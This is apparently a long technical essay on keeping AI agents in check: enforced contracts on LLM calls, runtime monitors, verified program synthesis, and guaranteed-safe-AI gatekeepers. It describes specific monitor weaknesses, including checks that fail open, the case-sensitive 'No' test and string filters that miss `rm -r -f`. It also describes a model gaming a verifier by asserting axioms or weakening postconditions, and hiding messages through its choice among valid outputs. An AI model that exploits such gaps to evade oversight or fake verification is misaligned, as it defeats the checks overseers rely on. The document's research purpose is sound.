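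The programs placed 5,017 constraints on these calls. Code enforced 78% of them, and the other 22% were stated only in the prompt. Among the constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, 67% were stated only in the prompt. Some of these can't be enforced by code, because no program can check whether a model "reasoned carefully". But 268 were simple formal requirements that code could have checked. For example, the program TradingAgents prompts a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, then checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

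Missing constraints are harder to count because they are absent from the code. Weng and colleagues had a model describe the purpose of each call but not how the code worked. A separate model, which never saw the code, derived the constraints that the purpose required, and they compared these with the constraints the program enforced. They reviewed the models' work by hand at each stage. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, only 5.3% met every expected constraint. The programs often checked that a reply had the right format but not that the proposed action was allowed.

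The 5.3% depends on what the models and reviewers thought each call needed, and other people might have listed fewer requirements. But some of the individual failures are hard to defend. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a tool call follows the policy. The program allows the call if the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable. Another program, STORM, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No". It rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

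The researchers found that most of the 1,697 gaps were harmless, but that in 114 the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a route to real harm. These 114 came from 60 underlying flaws, 38 of which caused the harmful behaviour in tests. Adding the missing constraint in code took between 1 and 366 lines. It stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and closed the flaw completely in 23. This is good evidence that enforced contracts can prevent harm even when they are short pieces of ordinary code, without temporal logic or a verifier.

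Several of the other 15 flaws needed a judgment about meaning, which a simple pattern can't make.

### What a monitor can't see

A monitor can act only on what its predicates describe. A predicate is a test with a yes-or-no answer, such as "the agent is calling the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42". In the AgentDojo runs, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some got the agent to give the attacker's answer in its text reply to the user. The other 18% used tool calls whose arguments were all legitimate values, so no predicate flagged them.

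A predicate can miss even a visible action if it describes the action too narrowly. One of Soteria's Toolathlon rules forbids destructive commands, which it detects by searching for four strings, including `rm -rf`. The command `rm -r -f reports` also deletes a whole folder without asking for confirmation, but it contains none of those strings. The PocketOS agent likewise deleted its database with a general-purpose command. In such cases, removing the permission is safer than listing every way of using it.

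Some harm appears only when several calls are taken together. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that spread a violation over a chain of harmless-looking calls, and cites success rates above 90%. A temporal rule can catch such a chain, but only if the trace records where each piece of data came from. ContrAgent infers the source by matching text, so it can lose track when the model paraphrases the data.

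A contract can cover more if its predicates can depend on judgment. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a contract can consult an "expert", which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and record the answer. The paper's travel contract permits a hotel booking only if the recorded rating is at least 7. This prevents an agent from booking an unrated hotel, however persuasive the hotel's website is, but it still permits booking a bad hotel if the website persuades the expert to rate it 8.

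## Verified synthesis and what a proof leaves open

Soteria can prove an agent's plan correct in advance, but it still needs a monitor because the agent may not follow the plan. When the result of a task is a program, verified synthesis can give a stronger guarantee by returning the program with a proof that it meets the specification. Anyone who trusts the proof can run the program after reading only the specification.

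### Calculating a program from its specification

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether there was a general method for designing circuits from specifications. The circuit receives one signal at a time and must answer each before the next arrives. A logical formula specifies which combinations of signals and answers are acceptable. Church wanted a method that would either produce a circuit satisfying the formula for every possible sequence of signals or show that no such circuit exists. Büchi and Landweber found such a method in 1969.

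Some specifications are impossible to meet even though they contain no contradiction. An example is "approve a refund today if and only if the customer will complain tomorrow". For any history of complaints there is a correct set of refunds, but no program could compute it in time, because each decision depends on what the customer does the next day.

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that the time needed to synthesise a program from a temporal logic formula grows, in the worst case, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, which may need a separate state for every combination of requirements still pending. The automaton's correct move can depend on future inputs, which a real system doesn't have, and making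 the automaton deterministic adds the second exponential. Synthesis is much faster for restricted kinds of formula, but it has mostly been practical for small controllers and circuits.

### Guessing a program and checking it

Newer systems have a language model guess a program and its proof, which a verifier then checks. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again until the verifier accepts or the attempts run out. The system in *SkillForge* (2026) allows up to five rounds, with 30 seconds for each check.

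Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker will reject anything they hallucinate. But unlike with Church's method, if all five of the loop's attempts fail, nobody knows whether the specification is impossible or the model just wasn't good enough.

Suppose a manager wants a program that finds the largest refund in each day's list, so that a person can look at it. In Dafny, the specification and a first attempt could be:

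```
method Largest(refunds: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |refunds| > 0
  ensures m in refunds
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |refunds| ==> refunds[i] <= m
{
  m := refunds[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |refunds|
  {
    if refunds[k] > m { m := refunds[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list isn't empty. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that the answer is one of the refunds and that no refund is larger. The program goes through the list and keeps the largest refund so far in `m`.

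This program is correct, but Dafny rejects it and reports that it can't prove either part of the postcondition. Dafny can't run the loop on every possible list, so it reasons about an arbitrary pass, and all it knows about `m` at that point is what the invariants state. There are no invariants yet. The model reads the errors and adds three below the `while` line:

```
    invariant 1 <= k <= |refunds|
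    invariant m in refunds
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> refunds[i] <= m
```

For refunds of $40, $15 and $60, `m` is 40 at the start, 40 after the first pass and 60 after the second, and the invariants hold each time. Dafny proves that they hold for every list, using the same reasoning as in Hoare's division example. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the third invariant covers every refund. The postcondition follows, and Dafny now accepts the program.

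People used to have to write these annotations themselves. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), writing them requires knowledge of logic that most developers don't have. Proofs can also be long. In CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

The manager can ignore the invariants, since a bad one can only make the proof fail, but has to check the `ensures` lines. Without `ensures m in refunds`, a program could return the largest refund plus a million dollars and still pass. For this small task, reading the specification takes almost as much effort as reading the program, so the manager gains little.

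### From internet standards to parsers

3DGen, which produced verified parsers for 20 network formats, works on a task where the gain is larger. A parser reads data from strangers, so a mistake can let an attacker take over the machine. The rules for valid data already exist in the prose documents that define internet protocols.

As Lahiri describes it, several AI agents translate the prose into 3D, a language for describing data formats. A separate tool generates test inputs from the draft, and the agents use the results to correct it. The EverParse compiler then turns the finished description into a C or Rust parser that provably matches it and uses memory safely. The formats include DNS, which looks up website addresses, and parts of the protocols that encrypt web traffic.

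The agents never write the parser, so they can't put a bug in it directly, but they can still misread the standard. For example, if a field gives a packet's length in four-byte words and an agent reads it as bytes, EverParse will produce a provably correct parser for the wrong format. Tests on real packets would probably expose this mistake quickly, because the parser would reject nearly everything. Misreading a rule that matters only for rare packets would be harder to catch.

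### How often models succeed

Proof search has improved greatly. In September 2026, Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse*.

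The published results for verified programs are more mixed, partly because they come from older models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that 82.2% of the Dafny tasks on the Vericoding benchmark were solved by at least one of the models tested in GPT-5's time. The figure was 44.3% for the 2,166 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 26.8% for the 2,361 tasks in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the proof, which probably explains part of the difference.

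*AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that writes and repairs verified Dafny programs. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues tested their own system, VCG, which writes a specification, a program and a proof in Dafny and then translates the program into Rust.

| Benchmark | Size | System | Verified | Verified and passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 programs | AxDafny | 92.7% | – |
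| LCB-Pro-Dafny, medium difficulty | 100 tasks | AxDafny | 52% | 6% |
| MBPP-Rust | 208 tasks, 10 attempts each | VCG | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| VeriContest (part) | 687 tasks, 10 attempts each | VCG | 22.5% | 19.2% |

DafnyBench is the easiest of these because it supplies the program and its specification, and the model only has to fill in annotations like the three invariants. The AxDafny result there used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and VCG used Claude Opus 4.7. Both models are now well behind the best ones, which would probably score higher.

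AxDafny scored low in the second row mainly because its programs were slow. Of its 52 verified programs, 44 were too slow for the tests and two used too much memory. Translating them from Dafny into Python may have slowed them down, but in either language, a postcondition about the answer doesn't require the program to be fast, so a user who needs the answer by a certain time has to specify that too.

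The largest project so far verified existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

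The specifications took little effort to write because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. The project converted each test into a statement about every input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude had to prove that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. OpenNET reports that the proof attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

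This result is impressive, but the specification is modest, since a library that decoded every photograph as a black square would satisfy it. On the other hand, nobody had to work out what each library was for, because practically everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard. Like 3DGen, that project could start from a document that experts had already agreed on, which most people who delegate a task don't have.

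### Proofs of the wrong thing

Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, used Opus 5.5 to formalise part of the company's software. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this as a way to find bugs, but they don't think it establishes that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with such work and so has an interest in this conclusion, but independent evidence also supports it.

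Vempaty and colleagues tested what a "verified" label covers by repeating a 2025 method in which a model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. They made ten attempts at each of the 164 simple programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they would finish and never read past the end of a list.

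Most of the code was fine, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs gave little evidence of that. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the verifier's acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the 2025 method, because the example in its prompt had no postcondition either.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition without such a reference can still be meaningful, as the two in the refund example are. Including a reference also doesn't guarantee that the postcondition is strong enough. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, they describe a condition named `MaxCorrect` that requires only a non-negative answer. A manager who saw only the name would probably approve the condition, even though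 a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

VCG sets a stricter standard by requiring every proof to refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs on MBPP-Rust failed the hidden tests, as did 14.8% on VeriContest. Some of those failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests rather than from faulty specifications.

VeriContest also checks the specifications, testing whether the precondition matches the intended one and whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of VCG's 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed these checks. That is 7.8% of all attempts. The best earlier result was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5 under different conditions. Most of the working programs therefore had specifications that failed these checks, which weakens the case for reading the specification instead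 of the program.

Human reviewers make similar mistakes, and automated tests have found weaknesses in specifications that experts had labelled strong.

Mathematics has the same problem. OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers came with 290 machine-checked files, and about 38 didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). In those files, the checker correctly confirmed a proof of some other statement, and somebody had to compare that statement with the paper to notice the mismatch.

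Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows verified synthesis at its best. No human has read its 17.4 million lines of Lean, but six checkers have confirmed it. People can rely on it because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for over 160 years. By contrast, a manager who defines which customers were "affected" by last week's outage may be the first person to write that definition down, and may have no other version to compare it with.

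Some requirements also can't be stated directly in the chosen language. TLA+, for example, is a language for describing how systems change over time. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), who teaches the language, reminds new enthusiasts that they need a property before they can verify it. A TLA+ formula is true or false of a single run, such as one day's sequence of refunds. "Changing the customer's name would not change the refund" compares two possible runs, so a TLA+ formula can't express it directly. Engineers can get around this by modelling two copies of the system side by side, but only if they realise they need to.

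### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof also has a trusted base, the parts that have to work correctly for the proof to mean anything. It includes the checker, any unverified code around the verified program, and usually the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't gain much confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified, because such systems can still have bugs.

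The best historical evidence about those bugs is Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy's *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three research systems with machine-checked proofs, each of which spreads a service over several computers. By reviewing the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
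|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of the bugs were serious. In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while saving a snapshot of its data could lose the data. The proof assumed that saving worked, and the unverified code didn't ensure that it did.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the number of errors found depends on where the researchers looked. Still, they found none in the verified protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked for what they covered. An agent's software would probably have the same weak points, because it has even more connections to outside services. Suppose a proof shows that a refund program never pays the same order twice, on the assumption that the bank confirms every payment it makes. If a confirmation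 gets lost, the program treats the payment as failed and sends it again. The customer then gets two refunds even though the proof is valid, because its assumption didn't hold.

One remedy is to verify more of the system. The Anthropic project worked on compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler couldn't undermine its proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, the kind of processor in most servers. Leip gives the same reason for working on compiled code.

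Even then, people have to trust a description of the machine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the no-crash guarantees apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, and to a modelled Linux environment on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover programs that call a library in some other way, or inputs larger than 64 megabytes.

The checker seems the easiest part to trust. Kleppmann describes proof checkers as small programs that are themselves verified, which makes it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past them. This description fits Lean better than Dafny, which relies on a large automatic solver. For important results, people can also run several independent checkers.

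Passing verification can be meaningless if the model can change what is checked. Dafny lets programmers mark a statement as an axiom, which it then accepts without proof, or turn verification off for part of a program. These features are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a model trying to remove an error message may use them to assume the result, since that can be the quickest way. AxDafny rejects programs that use such shortcuts. It would also be sensible to keep the agreed specification somewhere the model can't edit, since weakening a postcondition makes errors disappear too.

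These weak points matter for the systems that run AI as well as for the software that AI writes. In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published a survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey considers whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Some of that infrastructure looks like a good candidate for proof, such as the code that isolates one customer's data from another's, because its requirement is short and hardly anyone would dispute it.

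A programme at the British research funder ARIA aims to extend AI-assisted modelling and verification beyond software to science, engineering and decision-making (Ammann, 2026). Assumptions are harder to check in these fields. An engineer can test a model of a processor against the real chip millions of times, but a model of how customers, suppliers and a bank will respond to an agent's actions is much harder to test, and the customers can change their behaviour once the agent starts work.

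## Guaranteed safe AI and the open world

Suppose an AI agent runs the cooling in a warehouse full of vaccines that spoil above 8°C. Someone could prove that the agent's software never crashes or sends an invalid command. The vaccines could still spoil, because their temperature also depends on the weather, the insulation and how long people leave the door open. Researchers who work on guaranteed safe AI want proofs about outcomes such as whether the vaccines stay cold, which requires extending formal specification from software to the world around it.

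### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components that such a proof needs. For the warehouse, they would be:

- a world model, which describes how the temperature responds to the cooling, the weather and the door
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes, here that the temperature never exceeds 8°C
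- a verifier, which proves that the agent's plan meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The guarantee then has this form:

P(temperature exceeds 8°C, according to the world model) ≤ δ

Here δ is the highest probability of failure that people will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits collectively. A complete proof makes δ zero. If nobody can find one, the verifier may still establish a bound above zero, or produce an estimate of the bound that improves with more computation.

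All of these guarantees depend on the world model, which can be wrong, and they can weaken quickly as a plan gets longer. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong in any one step. If a plan provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, it meets it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and steps of an hour, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but less than 0.02% for a year. Raising it to 99% for a year would require a model that is wrong no more than about once a century. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to spoiled vaccines.

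Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited period, then switching it to a safe mode if nobody can verify it for the next period. Each proof covers fewer steps, but the risk still adds up over the year unless someone corrects the model during that time. They also recommend a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the warehouse warms faster than the model allows, a simple backup controller takes over and turns on the cooling. The backup has to suit the task, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

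Testing can also produce a numerical estimate of risk. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles in similar conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate would no longer apply. A world model could also wrongly assume that their behavior will stay the same. But somebody has to write down the model's assumptions about other drivers, so a regulator can object to them.

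### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
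| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want in any situation |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also examine the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Anthropic's constitution for Claude would be at about level 2 on the specification scale, which covers natural language interpreted by a black-box AI system. Soteria's formulas for the airline would be at level 3. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above on the verifier scale. At level 8, the verifier can stop at any time and report how much it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model.

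A single system can use world models of different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. But a rigorous verifier can't make up for a poor world model. A level 1 world model is a black-box simulator, so a level 10 proof about it would mostly establish facts about the simulator, not the real world.

### Gatekeepers

A proof is of little use if the agent can act without it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that secure hardware check for a proof before any dangerous action takes effect. A drone wouldn't fly, and a processor wouldn't run a program, without a proof that doing so met the device's formal specification. This arrangement, which the paper calls a provable contract, is a form of gatekeeper.

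The gatekeeper can be very simple even if the AI system is not. A proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, largely agrees. A gatekeeper avoids this problem because it needs to check only the plan and its proof.

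An attacker might target the hardware instead. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, which stops anyone from taking over the device. They acknowledge that an attacker could then disable a device by tampering with it.

They also think their approach is the only one that can guarantee control of AI systems more intelligent than people. Besides the argument from adversarial pressure, they rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the proof. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so even the shortest proof for a perfectly safe system could be impossibly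 long.

### Which DNA may a machine make?

DNA synthesis machines produce DNA from a sequence of letters that the user supplies. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that terrorists could use AI to design a virus and then have its DNA made. They want synthesis machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. How hard that would be depends on what the proof has to show:

| Rule for the machine | What someone has to know | Main weakness |
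|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | Which sequences a safety board has approved | Refuses harmless new sequences |
| Never make certain known pathogens | Which pathogens are dangerous | Allows dangerous sequences that nobody has listed |
| Make nothing that could help a virus enter a human cell | How its proteins interact with those on the cell's surface | Refuses some useful therapies and misses other kinds of harm |
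| Make nothing harmful to people | What the sequence would do in a human body | Nobody can check it |

The first rule takes one line:

make(s) → s ∈ approved

The gatekeeper only has to compare two strings of letters, with no biology involved. The hard part is making sure nobody can bypass the check. Omohundro says this is what he and Tegmark had in mind, with a biosafety board deciding what goes on the list.

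A list of approved DNA sequences would be an improvement if machines currently make whatever the user enters. But DNA has four letters, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters, and the list could include hardly any of them. A scientist who designed a new enzyme would have to wait for the board to approve it, and the board would have to judge whether the sequence was harmless, because the formal rule doesn't determine that.

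Both papers also describe more ambitious safety checks. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would design only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that verifies whether the risk of a sequence being used for harm is below a conservative limit. The agent's world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof that DNA is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

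Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that nobody needs such a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could use any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. This is the third rule in the table. She accepts that it would also exclude some helpful gene therapies, and that her broader plan for protection against dangerous DNA is beyond current capabilities. Dickson notes that a sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell with gene editing, which a test for viral entry wouldn't cover.

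### Has the problem only moved?

Dickson's doubts extend beyond DNA. He points out that nobody has proofs of this kind for any engineered system in the physical world, although they would have been very valuable long before modern AI. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but not on the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

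A world model also needs data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of scientists at Google who spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. He thinks the AI threats people worry about most will involve human bodies and minds, so neither the models nor the data will be ready soon.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because such a system could adapt its plan as it went along and might need only one plan to work, whereas a gatekeeper's model has to be right about every plan the gatekeeper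 approves.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework leaves the problem unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit". Developers have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, instead of showing that the AI system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

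Moving a problem can be worthwhile. In the warehouse, it replaces the question of whether the agent is safe with the question of how fast the building can warm up, which engineers can measure. But a list of threats in plain English also makes assumptions explicit, and it takes much less work than a formal model. A formal model also lets a machine work out what the assumptions imply for every plan. This is valuable only if the assumptions are good, and assumptions about the effects of a new virus wouldn't be.

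### Models that overestimate

Ammann's main reply to the doubts about accuracy is that a model can be useful without being exact. It may overestimate what could happen, as long as it never underestimates it. Suppose the warehouse is at 5°C and engineers have found that, with the cooling off, it warms by at most 0.4°C an hour whatever the weather and however people use the door. After n hours without cooling, the temperature T satisfies:

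T ≤ 5 + 0.4n

The agent could save money by switching off the cooling for three hours while electricity is expensive. T would then be at most 6.2°C, so the plan is safe. The real temperature might be only 5.3°C, but the proof doesn't depend on that figure. If the agent proposes eight hours, the bound is 8.2°C and the gatekeeper refuses, although the vaccines would probably have been fine. The gatekeeper therefore rejects some harmless plans as well as every plan that could spoil the vaccines.

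The bound isn't guaranteed if the warehouse can warm by more than 0.4°C an hour. If someone props the door open on a hot day and the warehouse warms by 1.5°C an hour, it reaches 9.5°C after three hours despite the proof. The owner could assume a maximum of 2°C an hour to be safer, but the gatekeeper would then reject any plan to switch off the cooling for more than an hour and a half. With a high enough maximum, it would reject almost every plan.

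A useful overestimate therefore has to be high enough to be safe and low enough to permit some work. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can achieve both for the properties that matter in AI safety. He also thinks a runtime monitor would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This second objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. But "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for something that needs such a monitor.

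Ammann also describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and the verifier only has to show that a simpler controller could still bring it back to safety over the next couple of steps. For the warehouse, the verifier would have to show every hour that turning on the cooling at that point would keep the vaccines below 8°C, which is much easier than proving a plan safe for the whole summer.

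### Where people are involved

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle people in a similar way. The world model lists things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. For the warehouse, the list could include a worker opening the door at any moment for up to ten minutes. This doesn't require a model of the worker's psychology, because opening the door can let in only a limited amount of heat.

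Guaranteed safe AI works badly for a chatbot that gives financial advice. If the world model allowed for every possible reaction, including a customer who reads a harmless sentence and sells their house, no advice would ever pass. Ruling out that reaction would require showing that it can't happen, which psychologists can't do with certainty. Excluding only unlikely reactions would require trustworthy probabilities for how people respond to messages that nobody has written yet.

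Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks that formally specifying safety for open-ended conversation looks intractable, and that the approach suits problems where individual choices matter little or average out. For example, a grid operator can bound a city's electricity demand without predicting when any one person will switch on an oven. Even then, the agent's own decisions, such as a sudden price cut, may lead people to all change their behaviour at once.

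Some bounds hold whatever people do. A $5,000 daily limit on refunds, for example, caps the loss however persuasive the customers are, but it wouldn't stop an agent from talking customers out of refunds they were owed. Overestimates seem most useful when the harm has to pass through something people can measure and limit, like heat or money, and much less useful when the harm lies in what someone comes to believe or decide.

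The problem returns if the AI system itself might manipulate people, which is one of the dangers Ammann wants to contain. Even an answer that meets the specification could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 delivery schedules are all acceptable, the choice among them can convey up to 10 bits. Ammann proposes that the gatekeeper demand a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI system can only give that answer or decline. The specification then has to settle every detail, as the contract for removing duplicates did, and few people could write such a specification for a delivery schedule. She would accept a limit on the amount of hidden information as a weaker alternative.

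### Safe programs that no rulebook certifies

Even with a perfect description of the world, logic limits what a gatekeeper can do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run. It has a finite rulebook of what to permit and another of what to forbid. Each verdict needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check in finite time. There are three possible requirements:

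- The program never performs a forbidden action.
- Its published output doesn't depend on a secret.
- It eventually answers every request.

The theorem applies to programs in any language that can express every computation, with no limit on how long they run. For each of the three requirements, no pair of rulebooks can sort all such programs correctly. For the first requirement, a rulebook can cover exactly the unsafe programs, but none can cover exactly the safe ones. For the other two, no rulebook can cover exactly the safe programs or exactly the unsafe ones.

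The first result holds because running an unsafe program long enough will expose it, but no finite record can show that a program will never do something. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and empties the company's bank account if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so no amount of testing can certify it as safe. The conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote the paper in November 2026.

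Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A rulebook that certifies only safe programs can't certify this one, so the search never ends and the program never does anything forbidden. The program is only slightly longer than the one that checks the rulebook's certificates.

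None of this matters much to a gatekeeper that may refuse safe actions, because it can simply refuse the programs it can't certify. Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition. Let O be the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, A the ones it does admit, and P all the permitted ones. It needs:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can satisfy this if a program can always decide membership in some set A between O and P. One example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. It rejects every program it can't prove safe, including some safe ones. Meijer likewise presumes that a plan is unsafe until someone proves it safe.

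The number of safe programs the gatekeeper rejects matters in practice. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on tiny models of programs, admitting only those in which the forbidden action appeared nowhere. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, so these figures are weak evidence about a well-designed gatekeeper, but they show that simple rules can reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow.

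The theorem rarely affects ordinary programs. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose status Pérez-Acle could determine. But a program written to defeat the test could delay its unsafe behavior until step 129. This supports requiring proofs, not just tests, when the AI system might be working against the gatekeeper.

A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. But in the worst case, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program. Testing a payment strategy or a flood defence in a sandbox also requires a model of the customers or the water, so the gatekeeper still needs a world model.

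The theorem is a bigger problem when refusing is harmful. On a power grid, for example, O can't be empty, so an acceptable action must always be available, perhaps from a backup controller. The forbidden action in the theorem is also a specific operation in a program, so the theorem doesn't help decide which real-world effects count as harm.

### ARIA's change of direction

The British research funder ARIA has backed a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop these ideas. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper from scientific world models and mathematical proofs, with safety guarantees similar to what people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme had three parts: a language for models and proofs, machine learning to help experts build them, and real-world applications.

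The machine-learning part ended first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explains that shortly before applications closed, he stopped choosing teams for it because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the required abilities anyway. The £18 million went to the programme's tools instead.

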